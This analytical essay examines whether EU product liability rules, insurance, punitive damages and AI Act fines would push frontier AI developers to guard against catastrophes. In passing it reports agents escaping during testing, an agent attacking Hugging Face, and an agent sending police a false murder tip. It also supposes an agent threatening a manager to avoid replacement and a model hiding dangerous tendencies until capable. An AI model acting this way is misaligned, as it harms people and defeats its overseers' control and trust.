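Anthropic's owners could lose their shares' value as well as the company's cash. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his six co-founders hold about 10% of the company, worth nearly 150 billion dollars at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A catastrophe that ruined Anthropic would destroy most of that. This gives them a strong reason to avoid ruin, but customers and governments could ruin the company even without the directive.

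### Where the missing cap makes a difference

Having no cap matters when the developer owes more than the old cap but no more than it can pay. Germany's old cap was 85 million euros. The table shows how large the total loss must be before compensation reaches that cap, and before it uses up all the money of a developer with 100 billion euros.

| Kind of harm | Compensation passes 85 million euros at a loss of | Compensation passes 100 billion euros at a loss of |
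|---|---|---|
| Like the attack scenario (r = 0.07) | 1.2 billion euros | 1.4 trillion euros |
| Like the agent scenario (r = 0.002) | 43 billion euros | 50 trillion euros |

If injuries and business losses rose in proportion to deaths, removing the cap would increase the developer's bill for any attack that killed more than about 80 EU residents, and each further death would add to the bill until about 97,000 people had died. In the attack scenario, the bill is twelve times as large without the cap. The difference is smaller for developers that expected claims in France or Italy, which had no such cap.

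In the agent scenario, the lack of a cap makes no difference because the developer would owe only 20 million euros. The loss would have to be four times as large for the old cap to apply. The developer would become insolvent only if the loss were more than twice the EU's annual output.

The directive's narrow list of compensable losses limits what the largest developers would pay more than insolvency does. Even an attack that cost 1 trillion euros would lead to about 70 billion in compensation, which a developer with 100 billion could pay.

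A developer could become insolvent much sooner if victims outside the EU and businesses suing under national law claimed on the same assets. A small developer would also run out of money sooner. One with 1 billion euros could not quite pay the damages in the attack scenario, and would pay nothing more for a worse attack. If small developers built models as dangerous as those of Google or Anthropic, the directive would deter them least.

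### The combined estimate

Delay and uncertain proof reduce the developer's expected payment much further. The estimates below combine each scenario's r with low, middle and high values of q, the chance that the claims succeed, and d, the discount for delay. The middle values are those estimated earlier. The low d assumes the developer pays after 16 years and the high d after three, both at a 10% annual return.

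| Scenario | q | d | Share of the loss the developer should expect to pay | Saving from a safeguard that cuts the risk by one percentage point (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, low | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.08% | 113,000 |
| Attack, middle | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.33% | 480,000 |
| Attack, high | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.6% | 3.9 million |
| Agent, low | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.007% | 6,600 |
| Agent, middle | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.03% | 27,000 |
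| Agent, high | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.1% | 105,000 |

The high estimate for the attack would apply if the Court of Justice settled both legal questions in the victims' favour and national courts presumed causation, leaving doubt only about whether the safeguards fell short. Even then, a safeguard worth 147 million euros to society would save the developer only 3.9 million. In the agent scenario, the high estimate of the developer's saving is about a thousandth of the 101 million euros society would gain.

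These percentages assume that the developer can pay. If an attack cost 10 trillion euros, a developer with 100 billion would owe 700 billion but could pay only a seventh of it, so the middle estimate would fall from 0.33% to 0.05%.

If the agent also disabled 2 million home computers and every owner claimed 200 euros, the high estimate for the saving would rise from 105,000 to 2.2 million euros. This change to the facts would matter more than any of the values for q and d. The directive would then give the developer a stronger reason to protect home computers than to protect intensive care units.

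### What insurers sell and what they exclude

Insurance could make more money available to victims, because an insurer could pay them even if the developer had failed. But the directive does not require developers to have insurance. Article 8 allows but does not require member states to compensate victims of insolvent companies through special schemes, preferably not funded from public revenue.

Little insurance is available for a catastrophe. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article from October 2026, reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models for up to 50 million dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the paper that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

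Anthropic warned investors in its IPO prospectus that after a catastrophe "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The company's insurance did not fully cover even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

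Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. In 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them removes cover for injuries and property damage under the part of a policy that deals with a company's products, as National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains. A developer would otherwise rely on that part if a court held its model defective. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

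Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it but does not require it to. Hindustan Times reports that American International Group and Chubb have that option, and that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, will advise clients to leave insurers that impose an exclusion. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks insurers now carry are "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes them. A victim's lawyers might therefore find an old policy that covers the loss, but they could not count on it.

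These are mostly American developments. European insurers write their own terms, though they often rely on the same reinsurers as American ones. Italy's new right to sue a defendant's liability insurer directly helps only if the defendant is insured.

### Could an insurer make a developer safer?

An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to demand precautions, as fire insurers do when they require sprinklers. According to Hindustan Times, insurers often test a model in simulations before covering it, and brokers expect them to require safeguards as a condition of cover. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that insurers facing rare but enormous losses would also model how those losses could happen, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation.

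In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005), the effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether insurers can observe how careful a company is. In the trillion-euro example, with a 0.2% risk, full cover would cost 2 billion euros before the insurer's expenses and profit. A developer that could go bankrupt instead would expect to pay only 200 million, so it would not buy full cover voluntarily. If the law required full cover and the insurer could verify a safeguard that halved the risk, the premium would fall by 1 billion, and the developer would gain as much from the safeguard as society did.

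If the insurer could not tell whether the safeguard worked, it would charge 2 billion with or without it. The developer would then save nothing by installing the safeguard, whereas without insurance it would have saved 100 million. Compulsory insurance would still make the developer pay for the danger, which might lead it not to release the model, but the developer would have less reason to make a released model safer.

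Insurers find frontier models hard to assess, and some have responded by limiting coverage. Bloomberg Law describes policies that cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, and others that exclude "black-box" systems the customer cannot explain. Nobody can fully explain why a large language model gives a particular answer, so such an exclusion could defeat the purpose of insuring one.

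Small policies also give insurers little reason to investigate. An insurer that has promised at most 50 million euros saves 250,000 euros on average by halving a 1% risk of catastrophe, whether the catastrophe costs 1 billion or 1 trillion. That might pay for some testing, but not for a serious study of how a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

In 2020 the European Parliament wanted to make insurance compulsory for operators of high-risk AI systems. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, argue that the law should require financial security only where an activity could cause serious damage and lead to insolvency. A restaurant whose serving robot might spill soup on a customer would rarely meet that test. A frontier developer would meet it for the risk of causing a pandemic, but not for most claims from its users. The Munich Re limit suggests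 that a legislature could not simply order developers to buy 100 billion euros of cover. It would have to start with a smaller amount, or allow them to set aside assets or pool their risks.

### Punitive damages for near misses

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil proposes making developers pay for a possible catastrophe before it happens. Courts would award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. They would estimate the uncollectable harm the developer risked, multiply it by its probability and spread the result over the cases in which victims can collect.

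Weil imagines a system with a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000, for a total of $81 billion at the $10 million per life that American agencies use. If the system were expected to cause ten smaller accidents, each would carry about $8 billion in punitive damages. The developer would then have a strong reason to prevent even an accident that hurt one person.

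The result depends heavily on the probability of extinction, which nobody knows. If the developer's experts convinced the jury that it was one in 100 million, the total would fall to 1.8 billion dollars. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, because a developer responds to what it expects to pay. But he also describes deep disagreement among experts about these probabilities, and juries cannot learn from experience whether their estimates are biased.

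Developers might also prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of severe harm. Suppose an agent threatens a manager to avoid being replaced. The developer could train it to write politer emails, or block messages containing threats, without changing the tendency that produced the threat. Weil tries to deal with this by increasing punitive damages according to how much the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. That works only if a court can tell a real fix from a cosmetic one. It cannot work for a danger that causes no small accidents first, such as a model that behaves well until it is capable of doing great damage.

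Weil's scheme could apply even when no catastrophe was close. He believes current insurance policies cover about $10 billion at most, roughly the value of 1,000 lives, and he would initially count any risk of harm above that amount towards punitive damages. A developer could raise this threshold by buying more cover.

Trout prefers to charge developers for the risk directly. In a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), he proposes that governments indemnify developers against losses private insurers cannot cover, in return for compulsory fees that rise with the estimated risk. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the risk. To encourage honesty, a scoring system would reward answers that proved more common than the group had predicted. Trout argues that developers would learn more clearly from such fees than from the alternatives which dangers they had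 to reduce. Governments could charge the fees without waiting for a small accident, but the fees would depend on the same uncertain probabilities that Weil's juries would have to use.

Neither proposal fits the directive, which provides for compensation and nothing beyond it. A member state that added punitive damages to claims under the directive would probably breach Article 3, which forbids stricter national rules. Other parts of national law offer little help:

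- German law does not provide for punitive damages. In 1992 the Federal Court of Justice refused to enforce the 400,000 dollars of punitive damages in a Californian judgment.
- France's highest civil court held in 2010 that punitive damages are not unacceptable in principle, but refused to enforce an American award because it was disproportionate.
- Italy's highest court took a similar view in 2017, in a case about an American judgment over a motorcycle helmet, but Italian judges can award punitive damages themselves only where a statute allows it.
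- Ireland and Cyprus, whose law of damages derives from English law, allow exemplary damages in some cases of serious misconduct.

American courts can award punitive damages, but normally only for malice or recklessness, and the US Constitution limits how far they may exceed the victim's compensation. Weil's proposal would require changes to the law in the United States as well as in Europe, where it would need a new kind of liability created outside the directive.

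### How nuclear law handles the same problem

Article 2 of the directive excludes nuclear accidents covered by international conventions that EU member states have ratified. Those conventions take almost the opposite approach to ruinous losses.

| | AI models under the directive | Reactors under the Paris Convention |
|---|---|---|
| What victims must prove | A defect and a causal link | A causal link |
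| Who is liable | Every manufacturer involved, and importers | Only the operator |
| Amount | No cap | At least 700 million euros |
| Insurance | Optional | Compulsory |
| Public money | Optional schemes for victims | At least 800 million euros more |

According to Tran, the state concerned provides 500 million euros of the public money, and the convention's members together provide 300 million. States can set higher limits or none. Germany made its nuclear operators liable without limit and required them to hold 2.5 billion euros in financial security. American law caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). The cap is now roughly 16 billion dollars. The operators of all American reactors would have to contribute most of that after an accident, so each has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

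A capped rule can cost a company more than an uncapped one. If an attack like the one in the scenario caused a loss of 100 billion euros, a developer would owe 7 billion under the directive. With a 12% chance of losing and a discount factor of 0.39, it would expect to pay about 330 million. A reactor operator whose liability is capped at 700 million would expect to pay or insure nearly all of it, because there would be no defect to dispute. The developer would expect to pay more than the operator only if the loss exceeded about 210 billion euros.

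Trout would bring much of this system to frontier AI. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have, and would have to insure that liability. *Catastrophic Liability* also considers nuclear power the closest parallel but concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Tran expects disputes over what counts as an AI incident, whereas people rarely dispute that a reactor leak is a nuclear incident. Insurers also have decades of experience with a small number of reactor designs, while AI developers replace their models about once a year.

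The nuclear industry did not become safe through liability alone either, since a reactor needs a licence and government inspectors can shut it down. Japan's experience shows that unlimited liability may add little. Japanese law made Tepco liable without limit for an accident at Fukushima, but required only 120 billion yen of insurance for the site. In 2008 Tepco's own calculations showed that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the plant, but the company had not raised the sea wall when one arrived three years later. Compensation has since exceeded 10 trillion yen, and the Japanese state took control of Tepco in 2012 to keep it solvent.

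## What have frontier developers changed because of liability?

Since families began suing, chatbot companies have restricted what their products do with teenagers. Frontier developers have also added safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks, and in 2026 some paused or delayed training. Claims under the EU directive can't explain these changes, because it doesn't cover models released before 9 December 2026. But the directive became law in late 2024, so developers have had time to prepare for it. The best evidence of how they react to liability comes from the United States.

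### Lawsuits over teenagers' suicides

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after growing deeply attached to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when he mentioned self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI.

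| Date | Lawsuits | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces new protections for minors |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI | |
| September 2025 | | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT |
| October 2025 | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Garcia and four other families settle | Character.AI and Google agree to undisclosed terms |
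| October 2026 | Eight US states sue OpenAI | Character.AI files for bankruptcy |

The timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed to these changes. OpenAI introduced its parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued. Character.AI lost users because of its ban, so the ban is less likely to have been only a public relations gesture.

However, the companies faced other pressures in the same weeks. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, demanded information about chatbots and children from seven companies, and parents of both boys testified in the Senate. California enacted a law on companion chatbots about two weeks before Character.AI announced its ban. The lawsuits also generated much of the bad publicity, so their legal and reputational effects are hard to separate.

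Meta is a rough comparison: in August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within weeks Meta was training them to avoid discussing romance or self-harm with teenagers. The report prompted the change, although Meta was also facing many lawsuits over its social networks.

The safeguards have not ended the lawsuits. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026, allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that it alerted nobody. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that they want children's access to ChatGPT restricted until its safety has been independently verified. If their account is accurate, the protections introduced after the Raine lawsuit did not work in his case. The eight states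 sued in the same week that his family's case became public. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the states' accusations resemble those that Meta had recently settled over teenagers' use of social media.

American law on these cases is still unsettled. In 2025, a federal court in Florida rejected Character.AI's argument that free speech protected its chatbots' output, at least at that early stage of Garcia's case. Another case raises the unresolved question of whether Section 230, which protects websites from liability for their users' posts, covers chatbots, according to *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, a New York Times article published in The Indian Express.

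Garcia's case ended 15 months after she filed it. At a 10% annual return, money due in 15 months is worth 89% of its face value today, compared with 39% for money due in ten years. Lawsuits over individual users affect a company much sooner than a case about a catastrophe probably would, and they are common enough for managers to learn what they cost.

Character.AI's bankruptcy also shows how quickly the money available to victims can shrink. Investors valued the company at more than a billion dollars in 2023, when it had no revenue. Its founders and dozens of employees left for Google in 2024 under a 2.7 billion dollar deal (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). When it filed for bankruptcy, the company cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", so lawsuits were only part of the reason. Any family that had not settled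 by then would have to compete with the company's other creditors.

### What developers say about severe harm

Developers cite the danger itself as the reason for their safeguards against severe harm. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its Claude Opus 4 model, including filters on questions about biological weapons. It said it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. Both companies had published their first safety frameworks in 2023, before the EU adopted the directive.

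OpenAI cites its own failures as reasons for stronger rules on cyberattacks and loss of control. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* presents the attack on Hugging Face as proof that the whole industry needs stronger standards. OpenAI had earlier asked California to strengthen its AI safety law (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It then asked Congress for binding national rules, arguing that the incidents had shown how hard it is to contain unexpected behaviour (Süddeutsche Zeitung, *OpenAI fordert verpflichtende nationale Sicherheitsregeln für KI*).

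These statements reveal little about how much the companies fear lawsuits. A company's lawyers would hardly want it to write that it added a filter to limit its damages, because a victim could quote that in court. Documents for investors are more informative, because a company has to warn shareholders about what could cost them money. Anthropic's IPO prospectus warns that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe, which shows that its managers treat catastrophic losses as a financial risk, but not that they changed a model because of it.

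Developers' fear of a public reaction is easier to document. Axios reported in October that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic had privately begun planning for the political and public backlash after a catastrophic incident, most likely a large cyberattack. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) repeats the report but notes that Axios cited no specific sources.

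Concern for reputation does not always make a company more careful. The newest complaints over the Tumbler Ridge shooting allege that OpenAI's public relations and policy staff overruled safety investigators who wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI says it is "absolutely false" that the executive named in the complaints was involved, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). If a court accepted the allegation, the case would be an example of a company protecting its image by not reporting a danger.

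### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI says that it suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that it lost ground to competitors as a result. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so without knowing whether other companies were applying comparable standards. The news site TechCrunch, on which InfoCom relies, connects the pause to a series of security incidents. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks but said the delay was unrelated to any incident.

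In September Altman said progress should be slower than it could be, and that no competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent* also reports that he said AI companies had designed their old safety policies for the release of a finished model. OpenAI now explicitly assesses safety before training runs that it expects to make its models much more capable.

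The directive gives a developer almost no reason to make these changes, because it hardly applies before release. A pause would also cost far more in lost sales than it would save in compensation. Anthropic's revenue was 33.2 billion dollars in the first nine months of 2026, or about 850 million a week. If its next model would raise revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would cost it about 500 million dollars in sales. Even if the delay were certain to prevent the attack scenario, it would save the company only about 48 million euros in expected compensation under the directive, after allowing for the chance that the victims lose and for a ten-year wait.

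### Asking for protection from lawsuits

Developers' lobbying is clearer evidence that they worry about liability for catastrophes. According to PPC Land, Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which the Democratic senator Bill Cunningham introduced on 4 February 2026, would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", such as mass deaths, if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. A developer that met these conditions would not be liable even if it had been careless. Tolomia (2026) reports in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI backed the bill.

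A company that expected to pay nothing would gain nothing from such a shield. If a developer spent 5 million dollars lobbying for a shield with a one in ten chance of becoming law, it would break even only if the shield were worth 50 million dollars to it. The developer should expect to pay roughly that much under the directive if the attack scenario were certain to happen, so a company spending 5 million would probably have larger American awards in mind. However, publicly supporting a bill can cost far less, and a company may also want a shield to reassure investors. OpenAI's support therefore shows that it considers the threat of liability real, but not how large it thinks the threat is.

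Anthropic opposed the bill and supported a rival one, Senate Bill 3261. According to Fortune (2026), the rival bill would create a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also make developers liable if their models caused children severe emotional distress, injury or death. Experts told Fortune that the liability shield Anthropic opposed was unlikely to pass.

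The two companies had disagreed in 2024 over California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have let the state sue developers over catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it, as did the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress. Anthropic asked legislators to drop most penalties that applied before any harm occurred and rely more on liability afterwards. It later said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill.

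Congress has considered protecting the auditors instead of the developers. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would require large developers to be audited twice a year and would shield the auditing organisations from liability. Developers that broke the rules could face penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). Auditors have reason to want the shield, because victims of an insolvent AI developer might otherwise sue them, as women with PIP's breast implants sued the company that had certified the implants.

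By the autumn, opposing all liability had become harder to defend. The Indian Express reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, both endorsed holding AI companies liable when their systems go rogue. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. He had supported a liability shield in April, so this was a marked change, although his framework might still include limits that favour developers.

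Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Anthropic in September of wanting a liability shield from the government. Blaze Media's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026) quotes his accusation but no such request from the company. An antitrust exemption also under discussion that month would let rivals agree to slow down, but would not protect them from victims' claims.

Campaigners want stricter liability instead of a shield. The Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or a billion dollars of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The attack scenario would qualify because it causes 1,000 deaths. The agent scenario causes 40 deaths and would qualify only because it disrupts hospitals and payment systems.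 The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, commented on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI. It said that the framework's backstop was liability for severe harm without a blanket exemption, and that this was the hardest part to pin down.

A US liability shield would not normally affect Europeans' claims under their own law. If one passed, the directive would therefore account for a larger share of what a developer could owe after a catastrophe.

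### Fines under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts more immediate pressure on frontier developers than product liability does, because the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for the most capable models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, but not that anyone was harmed. It can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, which could cost more than the fine.

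The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of released models, and another went to more than 30 companies about their training data. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, though officially it had only requested information.

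The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because the agents escaped during testing. Some lawyers think the act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If courts accept this interpretation, the AI Act will cover this danger, which the directive largely misses. Some members of the European Parliament want liability law to cover it too. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, has called for a new liability act that covers testing and development, while the centre-right says the AI Act is enough.

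### American courts

Several American authorities acted within a single week around the end of September. The Indian Express lists the following:

- Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI temporarily from developing new models without safety measures that an outside group had approved.
- A Californian non-profit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition law.
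- The public learned that the FTC was investigating AI companies' potential liability for harm to consumers.
- California's attorney general revealed a subpoena to OpenAI.

A court order that stopped development would cost a frontier developer far more than most damages awards, but damages could also be large. If an American jury awarded 5 million dollars for each of the 1,000 deaths in the attack scenario, the total would be 5 billion dollars, about ten times the 500 million euros that European courts would award under the earlier assumptions.

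American victims may still struggle to prove their cases. Negligence usually requires that the harm was foreseeable, and the law professor Ryan Calo told the newspaper that this could be difficult to show when a model behaves harmfully for the first time. California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (Common Dreams) explains that they can still dispute foreseeability and causation. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that the former FTC official Aaron Rieke told a panel in Washington that lawyers "aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company".

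### How much the directive adds

| Source of pressure | What triggers it | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | A negligent breach, even without any harm | Up to 3% of turnover, or a model's withdrawal from the EU |
| American courts | Usually an injury and proof of fault or a defect | Damages, sometimes punitive, or an order to change the product |
| Reputation | News of an incident | Customers, investors and employees |
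| Directive | A defect that hurts people or damages private property or data | 1.03 billion euros in the attack scenario, 20 million in the agent scenario |

For a developer with 33 billion euros in annual turnover, the maximum AI Act fine would be about 1 billion euros. Suppose the Commission imposed the full fine after a catastrophe and the developer paid it three years later. A safeguard that made the catastrophe one percentage point less likely would then save the developer about 7.5 million euros in expected fines, discounted at 10% a year. The directive would add 480,000 euros (6%) to that saving in the attack scenario and 27,000 euros (0.4%) in the agent scenario.

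The Commission might be more lenient. If the chance of a fine were 50% and the fine were a third of the maximum, the safeguard would save 1.25 million euros in fines. The directive would then add 38% in the attack scenario and 2% in the agent scenario. Including American claims and lost customers would make the directive's share smaller in every case.

Compensation under the directive has no cap, whereas the AI Act's fine is capped at 3% of turnover. For a developer of this size, compensation in the attack scenario would be about as large as the maximum fine. In an attack that killed 10,000 people, it would be ten times as large.

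### Side effects

Liability can also lead companies to protect themselves without making their models safer, and they have done this most visibly in their contracts. In 2023, OpenAI's business terms already required customers to indemnify it against third-party claims over applications they built with its models. Those terms predate the directive, but under it OpenAI could use them to ask the software company or hospital to reimburse what it had paid a patient's family.

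Sellers of finished products also push losses onto customers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves clients to bear its AI agent's losses. The directive would not change this, because it covers injuries to people, not lost money. But competition can lead companies to cover customers' losses instead. In 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised to cover certain copyright claims against their business customers.

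Developers might also keep products out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama models that could process images, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. That dispute was about data protection, so it shows only that a frontier developer will keep a model out of Europe for legal reasons. A rule that raises a developer's expected costs by a few hundred thousand euros is unlikely to make it withhold a model that earns billions there.

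A developer that fears having to disclose its records might keep fewer of them, but missing records could lead a court to presume a defect. Lawyers at Matheson advise medical companies to preserve evidence about a product's safety and the decisions behind it, and to make that evidence easy to retrieve.

Logs also help a developer find out what its own agents have done. Kahn reports that Anthropic apparently had to search old logs to learn that an agent had tried to fill in American visa applications and had sent the police a false tip about a murder. The discovery embarrassed the company, and the White House then ordered AI developers to disclose such incidents. If the company had deleted the logs, it would have avoided the embarrassment but kept running an agent it did not understand.

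The directive's open-source exemption might encourage developers to publish their models for free. In the US, however, Kahn warns that strict liability could discourage open-source AI, and Meta made a similar complaint in 2024 about the California bill, which had no such exemption.

Kahn also suggests that strict liability could push AI companies to compete with their customers. A developer that could have to pay for a software company's careless design might prefer to build the hospital scheduling program itself, so that it controls the agent's permissions and keeps the profit. This could make the program safer, but the hospital would have fewer suppliers to choose from.
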